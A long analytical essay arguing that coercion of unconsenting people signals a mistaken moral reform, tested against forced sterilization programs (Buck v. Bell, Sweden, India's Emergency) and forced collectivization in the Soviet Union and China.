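# Coercion of unconsenting people as a warning sign in moral reform programs

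## What is the proposed warning sign?

A moral reform program is an organized effort to change a practice because its backers think the practice is wrong or certain people need improving. Most people now regard some of these programs, such as forced sterilization and the forced collectivization of farms, as grave errors, and others, such as the abolition of slavery, as moral corrections. The errors often harmed people who had not agreed to them and could do little to object, while many of the corrections removed coercion. This pattern suggests that coercing people who have not consented is an early warning sign of a bad reform.

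In 1924, the board of a Virginia institution for the "feeble-minded" ordered the sterilization of Carrie Buck, an eighteen-year-old inmate. The US Supreme Court upheld the order in May 1927, by eight votes to one. In *Buck v. Bell*, Justice Holmes (1927) wrote for the court that the principle behind compulsory vaccination "is broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes". The institution's superintendent performed the operation that October.

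Britain's Contagious Diseases Acts of the 1860s, by contrast, began with compulsion that was later removed. In garrison towns and ports, the police decided which women were prostitutes, and those women had to submit to an invasive examination for venereal disease. A woman who refused faced hard labour or three months in prison (six after 1869), according to the Health Foundation, a British charity. The Acts did not require men to be examined. After a long campaign led by Josephine Butler, the House of Commons voted in March 1886 to repeal the Acts.

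The proposed warning sign is coercion of unconsenting people, on the claim that a moral reform that uses it is more likely to be an error than one that does not. Because the claim is about odds, a single coercive reform that turned out well would not refute it, nor would a mistaken reform that coerced nobody. The claim would be false if coercion were about as common among reforms that corrected a moral error as among reforms that were errors themselves.

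The proposed warning sign is coercion of people who never agreed to it, especially people without a voice, meaning those who bear a policy's burdens but cannot vote, sue, leave, publish or otherwise make their objection count. Enforcing a contract between two merchants is not a warning sign, because both accepted in advance that a court may force them to perform. A formal right to be heard does not always give someone a voice. Carrie Buck had a guardian, a hearing and appeals to three courts. But the superintendent who wanted to sterilize her had set the appeal in motion himself as a test case, according to Encyclopedia Virginia's *Buck v. Bell (1927)*, and her lawyer supported sterilization and called no witnesses.

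### Who counts as coerced

Most modern work on coercion starts from a 1969 essay by the philosopher Robert Nozick. In the simplified form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives, a person P coerces a person Q when six things hold:

1. P wants to keep Q from doing something.
2. P communicates a claim to Q.
3. According to the claim, P will respond to Q's doing it in a way that makes it less attractive to Q than not doing it.
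4. Q finds this credible.
5. Q does not do it.
6. Q holds back at least partly to make P's response less likely.

Nozick's account of coercion covers only coercion that works through the victim's will, and leaves out plain force. On that account, the forced sterilization of Carrie Buck was not coercion, because nobody needed her to choose anything. Kiener's *Coercion*, an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, counts both kinds, and this wider notion is the right one for judging reforms. Coercion here therefore means getting people to act or submit by force, or by a threat that leaves them worse off than they were entitled to be.

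The last few words of that definition are the subject of a long dispute. A threat and an offer can both take the form "I will do this unless you do that." For example, "your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a company selling the only drug that will save you. A threat proposes to make you worse off than some baseline if you refuse, and an offer does not, so whether a proposal counts as a threat depends on the choice of baseline.

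Nozick's best-known example is a slave owner who beats a slave every morning. One day the owner proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does some task. This is an offer compared with what the slave can expect on an ordinary day, but a threat compared with what anyone is owed. Nozick chose between these baselines by asking which one the recipient would prefer. That test gives the right answer for the slave but is less reliable as a general rule. Michael Gorr proposed using the recipient's preferences to choose the baseline in every case. On that view, an electricity company seems to coerce its customers when it threatens to cut off those who don't pay, since they would rather have the power for free.

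Alan Wertheimer's 1987 book on coercion, still the standard starting point, uses a moralized baseline instead. A proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the recipient worse off than they ought to be, which usually means that someone would violate their rights. The threat is coercive only if the recipient has no reasonable choice but to give in.

Both baselines make trouble for the warning sign. If the baseline is what people expect, an abuse that has gone on for long enough stops registering, because its victims have come to expect it. If the baseline is what people are morally owed, the sign threatens to become true by definition. On Wertheimer's view a mafia that demands protection money coerces, while a just state that threatens to seize the property of people who don't pay their taxes arguably does not. William Edmundson goes further and argues that a state enforcing just laws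 isn't coercing anyone. But then a reform that is right, and so violates nobody's rights, coerces nobody either, and "coercive reforms tend to be errors" tells us nothing. (Kiener lists circularity among the standard complaints against moralized definitions.)

A moralized baseline also lets the reformers decide who counts as coerced. Holmes argued that if the state can call on its best citizens to give their lives for the public welfare, it can ask "lesser sacrifices" of people who drain its strength. Anyone who accepted this argument would have denied that Carrie Buck had a right to keep her fertility, and so could have denied that threatening to sterilize her was coercive.

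It is probably best to settle what people were entitled to without relying on the reform's own justification. Records from the time usually show what people could claim before the reform began and what their society allowed others whose objections counted. For example, Virginians outside the state's institutions kept their fertility, the Contagious Diseases Acts left men alone, and free people did not expect to be beaten every morning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer thought several baselines were useful, with the choice depending on what is at issue. Where reformers use outright force, no baseline is needed.

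This reading has the awkward result that a slaveholder whom the state forces to free slaves counts as coerced, because keeping them had been legal until then. But a definition that left out the slaveholder would exclude the hardest case for the warning sign, and the sign would then not be worth testing.

### Who has not consented

Consent releases other people from duties (Dougherty 2021, *Consent*). For example, a surgeon who must not cut you may do so once you agree. The agreement must be informed, free of threat, and given by someone able to give it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* has the same three elements for medicine. So does *The Nuremberg Code*, which came out of the trial of Nazi doctors after the Second World War and rules out any element of "force, fraud, deceit, duress". Agreement can fall short of this standard in four quite different ways, which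 don't carry the same weight as evidence.

Some people refuse to comply. When a woman went to prison rather than submit to the examination, her refusal was evidence that someone who knew what the policy would do to her thought it worse than prison.

Many more people are never asked for their consent. In *The Wrong of Eugenic Sterilization*, Tarasenko-Struc prefers "non-consensual" to "forced" or "coerced" because some victims of the American programs were deceived or manipulated, and others didn't know about the procedure beforehand. But not being asked is a weak warning sign on its own. Governments don't get each citizen's consent to new traffic rules, even when the rules change how many people die on the roads.

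Some people, such as infants or people under anaesthetic, cannot consent. Doctors then turn to a proxy, or to "presumed consent", which amounts to a guess about what the patient would have agreed to. Someone else has to decide who cannot consent, and that person can be wrong or self-interested. A Charlottesville court declared Carrie Buck feebleminded, and a guardian appointed by the institution then acted for her. Historians have since found evidence that she had no mental illness.

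People in the last group did agree, but under pressure or on false information. They are the hardest to recognize from the outside. A woman under the Contagious Diseases Acts could "agree" to an examination to stay out of prison. Encyclopedia Virginia recounts that even before the state's 1924 sterilization law, the superintendent of Buck's institution sometimes released women only if they had an operation that sterilized them. Signed consent forms therefore prove very little until one knows what happened to the people who didn't sign. Deception is a further problem because it invalidates consent without being coercion, so the warning sign as stated would not apply to a program that relied entirely on lies.

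### Three claims that sound alike

People who call coercion a bad sign may mean that it is wrong in itself, that it is evidence of some other mistake, or that it causes mistakes.

Philosophers disagree about whether coercion is wrong in itself. The most common view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that coercion is wrong unless something justifies it. Some philosophers include wrongness in the definition of coercion, and others think coercion is a neutral tool that is very powerful and easy to abuse. Kant thought force was legitimate when it stops someone from hindering another person's freedom. But none of these positions settles whether a given reform has mistaken aims or rests on mistaken factual beliefs.

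The 1886 debate on the Contagious Diseases Acts separated the question of whether compulsion worked from whether it was right unusually clearly. A member could think it had worked and still vote against it. James Stansfeld, who moved the resolution, believed that the Acts had failed as a health measure, but he declined to argue the point and based his case on liberty and morals. The war secretary, Henry Campbell-Bannerman, supported repeal even though he read out figures that looked bad for it. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, he said that the number of soldiers constantly sick in the districts under the Acts averaged 3.87 per 1,000 in the decade before compulsory examination stopped in 1883, and had risen to 11.79 by 1885. The rate had also risen in stations where the Acts never applied, from 8.97 to 13.75, so the figures don't show how much of the increase came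 from ending the examinations.

The claim about evidence is that finding coercion in a reform should raise one's estimate that the reform's aims or factual beliefs are mistaken, which could be true even if coercion were morally neutral. In Astral Codex Ten's *Galton, Ehrlich, Buck*, an essay written largely as a dialogue, a character named Beroe argues that coercion was what made eugenics wrong and that voluntary versions deserve consideration. Another character, Adraste, replies that Francis Galton, who founded the movement, also asked for a voluntary version, and that people agreed with him and then built a coercive one. If Beroe is right, the coercion was most of the error and is little evidence about the idea behind it, whereas Adraste's reply implies that it was a symptom of something dangerous in the idea itself.

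The causal claim is that coercion helps produce error because people who fear punishment stop objecting, so the planners don't find out what is going wrong. John Stuart Mill similarly argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that intolerance roots out no opinions but "induces men to disguise them". Beroe ends the dialogue by warning that a society which bans speech or belief loses its ability to correct itself.

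If coercion is only a symptom of a misguided program, making the program voluntary will spare its victims but won't improve its aims. If coercion is a cause, letting people refuse and complain should also make the program better. The historical record bears mainly on the claims about evidence and cause, so those are the ones worth testing against it.

### Error and correction

In this vocabulary, an error is a reform that people now widely judge wrong, and a correction is one they now widely judge right. Both labels come from hindsight, and contemporaries often disagreed. In 1927 the newspaper in Carrie Buck's home town called the Holmes opinion "a genuine classic", and *Time* magazine described opponents of eugenics as "sentimentalists". Even Bertrand Russell, who criticized the American laws in 1929, objected mainly that the science was not yet good enough, and left open the possibility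 of wider laws. Virginia repealed its statute only in 1974 and apologized in 2002. The Contagious Diseases Acts also had respectable backing, with 2,500 physicians and surgeons signing a memorial in their favour, so someone who relied on expert opinion would have misjudged both policies.

Hindsight is also inconsistent. The biologist Paul Ehrlich, in *The Population Bomb* (1968), defended sterilizing all Indian men with three or more children as "coercion in a good cause". Astral Codex Ten points out that he later won major scientific prizes, while University College London took Galton's name off a building. People who know how events turned out also tend to think the warning signs were more obvious than they were.

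A warning sign is useful only if people can recognize it at the time, and coercion is fairly easy to recognize. People in 1927 could see without modern genetics that Virginia meant to sterilize a woman by official order, and Holmes made the compulsion explicit when he compared it to vaccination. The false diagnosis was much harder to see. But supporters of the compulsion took it for care. Holmes described the operation as a sacrifice "often not felt to be such by those concerned", and the statute presented it as a benefit to the patient.

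People who train AI systems have a similar problem. In a common training method, a model produces many outputs, and each gets a score, called the reward signal, that determines which outputs training favors. For a sum or a piece of code, the score can come from checking whether the answer works. For a moral question, it usually comes from the judgments of raters, who may be people or other models. If the question is contested, there is no agreed answer to check against, so raters fall back on the opinions of their own time and circle. A panel of educated Americans in 1927 might well have rewarded a model for agreeing with Holmes. A developer who worries about this would want a warning sign that raters can recognize in a proposed reform without knowing how later generations will judge it. Coercion of unconsenting people is an obvious candidate.

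## What happened in the forced sterilization programs?

American sterilization laws mostly applied to people a state had already confined to an institution. The head of the institution chose whom to sterilize. In California hardly anyone could stop him, because the law let superintendents authorize the operation for anybody committed to their care, according to Kaniecki, Novak and colleagues (2023), in *Racialization and Reproduction*. Virginia's 1924 law had many more formal safeguards, so it is a better test of whether such safeguards protected patients.

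### The safeguards in Virginia

Holmes described the procedure in his *Buck v. Bell* opinion. The superintendent first petitioned the institution's board, giving his reasons under oath. The inmate and a guardian then received notice of a hearing, which the inmate could attend, and the board had to keep the evidence in writing. If the board ordered the operation, the inmate or the guardian could appeal to the county's circuit court, and then ask Virginia's highest court to take the case. Holmes had no doubt that this procedure provided due process.

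Lombardo (1985), in *Three Generations, No Imbeciles*, used private letters and the institution's minutes to trace Virginia's sterilization law largely to a doctor's fear of lawsuits. The doctor, Albert Priddy, was the first superintendent of the Virginia Colony for Epileptics and Feebleminded, and he began sterilizing women in 1916 under a vague clause that allowed "moral, medical and surgical treatment". One of them was Willie Mallory, a Richmond mother of twelve whom the police arrested one night while her husband was away working at a sawmill. She later testified that a doctor tested her mind by asking whether she could tell if there was salt in the bread and whether she knew how to tie her shoes. He could find no ground for committing her until a probation officer suggested "unable to control her nerves".

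Priddy sterilized Willie Mallory and her daughter Jessie, and kept another daughter, fourteen-year-old Nannie. George Mallory hired a lawyer and also wrote to Priddy himself, telling him "I am a humanbeen as well as you are". Priddy replied that if Mallory dared to write again he would have him arrested. The courts freed Nannie before anyone operated on her. Her mother's claim for damages failed, but the trial judge reportedly warned Priddy to stop sterilizing patients until the law changed. A fellow superintendent later recalled that the suit had frightened all of them. (Priddy carried on, now recording "pelvic disease" as the reason.)

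Priddy's first attempt at a sterilization law won a single vote in committee. His colleague remembered the legislators saying, "They might get all of us." By 1924 the state was short of money and the governor wanted to relieve crowding in its institutions. Aubrey Strode, a lawyer and former state senator, drafted a bill that covered only inmates of those institutions, and it passed with two dissenting votes. Strode included notice, a guardian and a hearing so that judges would allow the operations, because courts elsewhere had struck down laws without these safeguards.

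### Who spoke for Carrie Buck

In January 1924 Carrie Buck was seventeen and seven months pregnant. Her foster parents, J. T. and Alice Dobbs, asked a court to send her to the Colony as "an epileptic and feeble-minded person" (*Petition to Commit Carrie Buck*, 1924). On the same day a justice of the peace and two doctors found that she was one or the other, without deciding which (Shackelford, Coulter and Williams, *Carrie Buck Adjudged "Feeble-minded or Epileptic"*, 1924).

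Buck said later that Mrs. Dobbs's nephew had raped her while Mrs. Dobbs was away. Lombardo thinks the couple wanted to protect the family's reputation. Their evidence was odd, because they described peculiarities in her since birth, although she had not lived with them until she was three or four, and they told Priddy they would gladly take her back once he had sterilized her. Her school had promoted her to the sixth grade, and the year before she left, a teacher described her behaviour and lessons as "very good".

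Buck's guardian, Robert Shelton, was the only guardian the Colony's patients had for at least ten years, and he often represented as many as twenty-five at once. The work was so light that he agreed to take a smaller fee than the law allowed. At Buck's hearing, Strode asked whether she had anything to say, and she answered, "No sir, I have not, it is up to my people."

Shelton chose Irving Whitehead, a friend of Strode's since boyhood, to handle the appeal. Whitehead had sat on the Colony's first board and regularly moved to approve Priddy's sterilizations, and earlier that year the Colony had opened a building named partly after him. At the trial in November 1924, Strode presented eight witnesses from around Buck's home and four experts. One expert, the eugenicist Harry Laughlin, had never examined her and relied on facts that Priddy mailed him. Of the eleven people who testified in person,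 seven had never met her or would not give an opinion of her mind. Whitehead could have used this to challenge the Colony's case, but his cross-examination was so weak that it was often hard to tell which side he was on.

Whitehead also reported to the other side. In February 1925 he briefed the state hospitals' general board, which had authorized the test case, and that December he and Strode told the Colony's board that the case was "in admirable shape" for the Supreme Court. Lombardo concludes that Whitehead intended to lose. Whitehead attacked the science of eugenics only after the Supreme Court had ruled and opponents had begun to protest, in a petition for rehearing that the court denied.

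The case for a hereditary defect also depended on Buck's baby, Vivian. The evidence about Vivian was a remark that she was "not quite normal" at seven months. She later made her school's honor roll, before dying of an infection at eight. Astral Codex Ten mistakenly reports that Carrie made the honor roll. Even the state's witnesses had classified Carrie and her mother as "morons", which was then a milder label than the "imbeciles" of Holmes's famous line.

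After the operation, the Colony placed Buck with a family as a domestic helper, and it could take her back if anyone complained about her behaviour. She married, sang in a church choir and read a great deal, and she died in 1983.

Buck had every protection on Holmes's list, but the people who were supposed to use them for her were working with the people who wanted her sterilized. The Mallorys had fewer legal protections but did better, at least for Nannie, because George Mallory was outside the institution and had picked his own lawyer. Whether someone has a voice probably depends more on the independence of their representative than on the number of hearings.

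### How many people, and what their consent was worth

Programs in 32 U.S. states sterilized more than 60,000 people, according to *Victims of eugenic sterilisation in Utah* (Tabery, Novak and colleagues, 2023). Virginia sterilized over 8,300 of them between 1927 and 1972, and California sterilized about a third of the total. *California's Sterilization Survivors* (2017) estimates that as many as 831 of California's roughly 20,000 victims were still alive in 2016, at an average age of nearly 88.

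Astral Codex Ten gives a wider American range of 60,000 to 150,000 sterilizations. The upper end may come from a different set of operations. *Centering disability visibility in reproductive health care* counts almost 70,000 forced sterilizations in the early twentieth century, and separately more than 100,000 to 150,000 state-sanctioned and federally funded ones around the 1970s. The lower figure is the safer estimate for sterilizations under the eugenic laws.

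California institutions usually pressured people into sterilization by making it a condition of release. The superintendent of Norwalk State Hospital thought that everyone "of the proper age should be sterilized before leaving", and other institutions had similar policies. Kaniecki and colleagues compared sterilization recommendations from 1920 to 1945 with census records and found that Asian-born women were recommended for sterilization at twice the rate of women born in the United States.

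Sweden's program is the hardest to classify because most of its patients had signed an application. *Suitable Sweden* notes that the country's first law, which took effect in 1935, allowed sterilization without consent. The broader law of 1941 was based in principle on consent, and neither law allowed physical force. About 63,000 people, mainly women, were sterilized, according to the European Disability Forum's *Sweden's legislation on forced sterilisation*.

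The final report of a Swedish government inquiry, 1997 års steriliseringsutredning's *Steriliseringsfrågan i Sverige 1935*, concluded in 2000 that many people who had formally applied for sterilization or agreed to it did so under coercion or something close to it. For the inquiry, two researchers read just over a thousand sterilization applications. They judged that about a quarter came from people in a situation resembling coercion, such as needing the operation to get out of an institution, and another 9 percent from people who signed under pressure. They found no sign of either in half of the applications. If the sample is representative, a little over 20,000 operations were coerced. The historians Broberg and Tydén also arrived at about 20,000, according to Forum för levande historia, a Swedish public agency.

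Many of the other applicants were poor women worn out by having many children. They had little access to contraception, and could sometimes get an abortion only if they agreed to be sterilized. Women who faced no such condition were not coerced by a threat, but their choice was hardly free.

As early as 1947, Sweden's parliamentary ombudsman sharply criticized the practice of making patients accept sterilization before discharge. Parliament and the government did little in response, and doctors went on sterilizing people against their will into the 1970s, according to the inquiry's findings as reported in Läkartidningen, a Swedish medical journal. Sweden took decades to stop the sterilizations even though it was a democracy with a free press and an official whose job was to take complaints. In 1999 parliament voted to pay each victim 175,000 kronor.

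In 1928 the Canadian province of Alberta passed a sterilization law that required consent from the patient or from someone acting for them. In 1937 it dropped that requirement for people whom its Eugenics Board considered mentally defective. By the time the province repealed the law in 1972, surgeons had sterilized about 2,800 people.

Nazi Germany openly sterilized people without their consent. Under a law of July 1933, doctors reported patients to "hereditary health courts", and the police could bring in anyone who refused the operation. Historians usually estimate that the regime sterilized about 400,000 people. The law, like Virginia's, drew on an American model statute published by Laughlin. The regime later murdered disabled and mentally ill people, about 300,000 of them according to Astral Codex Ten.

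Signatures have been just as unreliable as evidence of consent in more recent programs. In Peru's sterilization campaign of the late 1990s, 35 of 56 women interviewed by the national ombudsman's office said they had signed an authorization. *How law legitimized and later recharacterized forced sterilization in Peru* reports that two of the 35 had signed after the operation, and six had signed under pressure or without knowing exactly what the document was. Another woman, whose case went to a United Nations committee, said she had to sign a document to receive food for her children.

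### India's Emergency

Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared a state of emergency in June 1975, and her government jailed opponents and censored the press. Her son Sanjay, who held no government office, took up population control. According to an account that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he gave the chief minister of every state a sterilization quota to meet by any means possible, and senior officials who did well received gold medals.

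Government employees lost pay and promotions until they had been sterilized or had persuaded their assigned number of other people to be. Other people needed a sterilization certificate to renew a driving or rickshaw license, or to get free hospital treatment. Police picked up poor people with no salary or license to lose at railway stations and bus stops for sterilization, regardless of age or marital status.

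Foreigners had been urging something like this for years. In the same book that defended coercion in India, Paul Ehrlich wanted the United States to send helicopters, vehicles, surgical instruments, and doctors to help train Indian staff to perform vasectomies. Astral Codex Ten reports that President Lyndon Johnson had made American aid conditional on sterilizations, that the World Bank under Robert McNamara did the same during the Emergency, and that the Ford and Rockefeller Foundations provided much of the money. Afterwards the *Washington Post* worried that the campaign had set back population control by a generation. It quoted a West European economist who called compulsory sterilization "an obscenity" and then argued that birth control in India had to be compulsory.

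Astral Codex Ten estimates that India sterilized about eight million people in two years and guesses that well under half were volunteers by modern standards. The total may be higher, since the Shah Commission, the official inquiry that followed, recorded more than ten million operations. Nobody knows how many people had a real choice, so any figure for forced sterilizations is a guess, but the number almost certainly runs into the millions.

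Most of these people could vote, and when Gandhi called an election for March 1977, her Congress party lost power for the first time since independence. She and Sanjay both lost their own races. The quoted account names Uttar Pradesh and Bihar as the states that went furthest past their targets, and Congress did not win a single seat in either. Voters there were also angry about other things, including the arrests and the demolition of slums, so sterilization does not explain the whole result. The new government gave up compulsion, so the campaign lasted less than two years, compared with forty-five years of sterilizing inmates in Virginia.

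### Was the mistake the aim or the compulsion?

India's campaign aimed to reduce the number of births and had no theory of bad heredity behind it, and it sterilized far more people than the American, Swedish, Albertan and German programs combined. That is hard to reconcile with the common view that the error in this history was eugenics, the project of deciding whose children the world needs fewer of. Yet population control has largely escaped the stigma that eugenics carries. Astral Codex Ten concludes that society doesn't care about coercive sterilization when eugenics isn't involved. When an interviewer asked Ehrlich in 2015 whether he stood by *The Population Bomb*, he said, "My language would be even more apocalyptic today."

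On the other reading, only the compulsion was to blame. The best evidence for this is Dor Yeshorim, an organization that has something like the eugenic aim but uses no force. It screens for genetic mutations common among Ashkenazi Jews, so that two carriers of the same deadly condition don't marry and have a child with it. Beroe, the character in the dialogue who defends voluntary eugenics, cites it as an example, and hardly anyone would put it in the same category as the Virginia Colony.

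Comparing Dor Yeshorim with India is weaker evidence than it seems that compulsion is what makes these programs dangerous, because if we count force as the harm, a program without force will look harmless whatever its backers believe. Priddy's ideas about heredity would have been just as false if his patients had volunteered, and he held them in contempt before the surgery. He placed the Bucks in a "shiftless, ignorant, and worthless class", and someone who thinks that way is unlikely to take a refusal seriously. Lombardo doubts that heredity was Priddy's main concern. He argues that Priddy was obsessed with the sexual morals of poor women, and that eugenics gave him a respectable reason to act on that obsession.

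Coria, a third character in the dialogue, argues that Ehrlich's mistake was about the future. If the population bomb had been real, Coria says, mass sterilization would have been the only way to save the world, and Ehrlich did what a citizen should do by taking his case to governments. That may be fair to Ehrlich, but it is not much help to anyone who has to judge a program before its predictions can be checked. Ehrlich was extending the trends of his day, and few forecasters foresaw the jump in harvests that proved him wrong, but readers could see at the time that he was proposing force. In both cases, a sense of emergency also made waiting for people to agree look irresponsible. Holmes feared "being swamped with incompetence", and Ehrlich compared population growth to cancer.

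Even someone who blames only the compulsion has to answer Adraste's argument that voluntary programs tend to become compulsory. Benefits big enough to justify eugenics are also big enough to tempt people to go beyond volunteers. Alberta's law moved from consent to compulsion in nine years. *Kallmann Syndrome* describes a sterilization plan that German officials drafted in 1932, inspired partly by Laughlin. The draft required consent, but the 1933 law did not. Hitler was in power by then, so the change is weaker evidence that voluntary programs become compulsory on their own. India had paid volunteers for years before the Emergency quotas.

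Sweden's laws moved in the opposite direction, from allowing sterilization without consent to requiring agreement, at least in principle. Beroe objects that any good idea would turn bad if someone imposed it violently, so people could use the argument to condemn anything unpopular. The objection is partly right, but some programs do seem more likely than others to become coercive. Priddy had crowded wards and Indian officials had quotas, so they had something to lose from every refusal. Nobody loses a promotion or a gold medal when a couple ignores Dor Yeshorim's advice.

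## What happened when farming was collectivized by force?

Collective farming is a better test of the effects of compulsion than sterilization, because large numbers of people have chosen it and governments have forced many millions of others into it. On a collective farm, families pool their land, animals and tools, work together and share what they produce. If the voluntary farms did tolerably well and the forced ones were disasters, force is a more likely cause of the disasters than collective farming itself.

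### The Soviet drive and the spring of 1930

In the late 1920s the Soviet government was struggling to get enough grain from the countryside. In *Liquidation of the Kulaks as a Class*, the historian Lewis Siegelbaum traces Stalin's enthusiasm for collective farms to his beliefs that large mechanized farms would yield a bigger surplus and that the "kulaks", the supposedly rich peasants, were enemies the state had to eliminate. Party agitators tried persuasion first and often met with mockery. By June 1929 about one million of some 25 million peasant households had joined collective farms.

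The Soviet Union's first Five-Year Plan called for collectivizing 20 percent of the arable land. In January 1930 the party's Central Committee raised the target to "the huge majority of peasant farms" in the main grain regions by that autumn. Brigades of factory workers went to the villages to help. Officials could label anyone who resisted a kulak, and a kulak could lose everything and be exiled, sent to a labor camp or shot. *The Years of Hunger* (Davies and Wheatcroft 2004) counts 381,026 households, or about 1.8 million people, exiled by the state in 1930 and 1931. Nearly ten million households entered collective farms in January and February 1930.

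Stalin then appeared to change his mind. In *Dizzy with Success*, which the party newspaper *Pravda* printed on 2 March, Stalin (1930) boasted that half of all peasant farms had already joined collectives, and blamed local officials for forcing peasants to join. "Collective farms must not be established by force," he wrote. He complained that officials in parts of Turkestan had threatened to send in armed men and cut off the irrigation water of peasants who weren't ready to join.

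Peasants took him at his word. The figures below are from Davies and Wheatcroft, and the shares for 1929 and 1930 assume 25 million households.

| Date | Households in collective farms | Share of all households |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 June 1929 | 1.0 million | 4% |
| 10 March 1930 | 15.0 million | 60% |
| 1 September 1930 | 5.5 million | 22% |
| 1 January 1931 | 6.6 million | 26% |
| 1 June 1931 | 13.0 million | 53% |
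| 1 June 1932 | 14.9 million | 62% |

Siegelbaum puts the March 1930 peak a little lower, at 55 percent. An official Soviet publication, *The reconstruction of agriculture in the Soviet Union*, gives a figure of 5.8 million collectivized households for May 1930, so nearly everyone who left did so within about two months.

The September figure is the closest thing to a vote on collective farming, and it probably overstates the support. Collective farms got tax exemptions, and a family that stayed outside could still be classed as kulak. On the other hand, some of the departures were only on paper. Stalin's article mentioned collectives that existed only in "boastful resolutions", so their members had nothing to leave. Opinion, or perhaps pressure, also varied widely by region. In January 1931, collectives had 60 percent of households in the North Caucasus and 8 percent around Moscow. My best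 estimate from the table is that willing members made up somewhere between the 4 percent who had joined before the drive and the 22 percent who were left after it.

In 1931 officials used steadier methods to bring peasants back to the collective farms, and collective farmers visited reluctant neighbors at home. A survey that year found that independent households earned more money than collective ones and paid about the same in taxes, levies and loans, so ordinary taxation gave them little reason to join. Davies and Wheatcroft consider the loss of land a far more important pressure, since independent families had much less to farm than collective ones. Many also joined because they feared being classed as kulaks, which brought crippling taxes. In Karelia, officials classed a man as a kulak although he had less than a hectare of land and lived by fishing and carting. They sold his sewing machine,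 clock, samovar, mirror, divan and two fishing nets to pay the tax. He petitioned Stalin with the signatures of all nineteen members of his settlement, but the Karelian authorities turned him down.

Soviet officials insisted throughout that joining the collective farms was strictly voluntary. Their statements are no better evidence of consent than the signed forms in the sterilization programs. Unlike India's voters in 1977, Soviet peasants had no election in which to object.

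Even party officials found it hard to object. In February 1931 the party leadership in Eastern Siberia asked to apply the 50 percent target only in its main grain districts, since people elsewhere lived by herding, hunting or prospecting for gold. Stalin replied that the target was a minimum. When the regional secretary, Leonov, raised the issue again, Stalin wrote "Leonov is right" on the telegram and then crossed the words out.

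### Grain and famine

*The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33* (Markevich, Naumenko and Qian, 2024) reports that Ukraine's grain harvest fell from 23.2 million tons in 1930 to 16.8 million in 1931 and 9.1 million in 1932. The state still took 4.2 million tons of the 1932 crop. That left about half a kilogram of grain per person per day in the Ukrainian countryside, where people needed 0.78 kilograms. If the state had taken only enough to feed Ukraine's own towns, everyone in Ukraine could have had 0.79 kilograms a day. The other republics grew enough to feed themselves without Ukrainian grain.

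The state also blocked peasants' ways of escaping the famine. In August 1932 it introduced the death penalty for stealing collective-farm grain, and in December it introduced internal passports to keep peasants out of the towns. In January 1933, as deaths approached their peak, it barred peasants from leaving Ukraine and the North Caucasus.

Estimates of deaths in the whole Soviet Union range from under 5 million to 10.8 million. Davies and Wheatcroft show why the range is so wide. Their lowest figure, 4.6 million, consists of 2.9 million excess deaths that officials registered, about 1.4 million in Kazakhstan, which had no registration system, and 0.3 million in camps and exile settlements. But the 1937 census found 6.3 million fewer people than the registered births and deaths implied. Excluding Kazakhstan and the camps still leaves 4.7 million people missing. Davies and Wheatcroft guess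 that 3.6 million of them were infants and people in the non-European republics whose deaths had gone unrecorded over the whole decade. They assign the other 1.1 million to the famine, for a total of 5.7 million. Three Russian demographers placed far more of the missing in the famine years and estimated 8.5 million deaths.

Historians also disagree about how much of this was the fault of collectivization. Davies and Wheatcroft think that natural conditions did much to cause the bad harvests of 1931 and 1932, and they found no evidence of a program of genocide against Ukraine. Naumenko (2021), in *The Political Economy of Famine*, argues that the weather does not explain the harvests. She also found that more people died in the Ukrainian districts that were more collectivized, even when she compared districts with similar climate and past productivity. Tauger, in *Counter-Reply to Naumenko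 on the Soviet Famine in Ukraine in 1933*, says that her calculations rest on invalid evidence. (Davies and Wheatcroft think Tauger makes the 1932 harvest out to be worse than it was.)

The later work with Markevich and Qian adds that the state took more grain from provinces with more ethnic Ukrainians than from others with similar harvests, and that more people died there. The researchers estimate that if Ukrainians had died at the same rate as everyone else, the death toll in Ukraine would have been 92 percent lower. No document shows Stalin ordering this, but he worried that the government "could lose Ukraine", and peasants there had resisted collectivization especially hard.

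### China and the right to leave

China's collectives seemed to work at first. In the autumn of 1958, the government merged them into huge "people's communes". The grain harvest fell from 200 million tons in 1958 to 170 million in 1959 and about 144 million in 1960, according to official figures. In *Collectivization and China's Agricultural Crisis in 1959-1961*, the economist Justin Yifu Lin (1990) estimates 30 million excess deaths and argues that the main cause was the loss of the right of exit, meaning the practical ability to leave an arrangement without ruinous loss.

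Lin starts from the difficulty of supervising farm work. Nobody can easily tell who weeded carefully, so members have to motivate themselves to work hard, and they do so only if they expect to lose something later by slacking. Suppose ten families share a harvest equally. A family that works hard adds 20 sacks of grain to the common store, and it would give up as many as 8 sacks to avoid the effort. A family that slacks adds 5 sacks with no effort.

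- If all ten families work hard, each receives 20 sacks and is 12 ahead after effort.
- If one slacks, the store holds 185 sacks. The slacker gets 18.5, and the others are 10.5 ahead.
- If everyone slacks, each family gets 5.
- A family that leaves and works hard on its own land is 10 ahead.

In a single season, a family always gains by slacking. Hard work adds 15 sacks to the store, but only 1.5 of them come back to the family that did the work, and the family would give up 8 sacks to avoid the effort. Over many seasons, slacking may leave the family worse off, because the other families can leave. The slacker gains 6.5 sacks once and then has to farm alone, which brings in 10 a year instead of 12. By the fourth year the losses exceed the gain. A family will therefore keep working if it values a sack next year at more than about 0.76 of a sack now. Lin argues that once nobody could leave,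 this threat disappeared, and each season became a game played only once. In the example, every family then ends up with 5 sacks a year instead of 12.

A weakness in this argument is that families who can't leave can still punish a slacker by slacking themselves. On the same numbers, the slacker would then lose 7 sacks a year, instead of the 2 lost if the others left, so in theory this should be the stronger deterrent. It is safer to conclude that being able to leave limits the damage when a collective fails. Families who can leave fall back to 10 sacks a year, while those who can't are stuck at 5.

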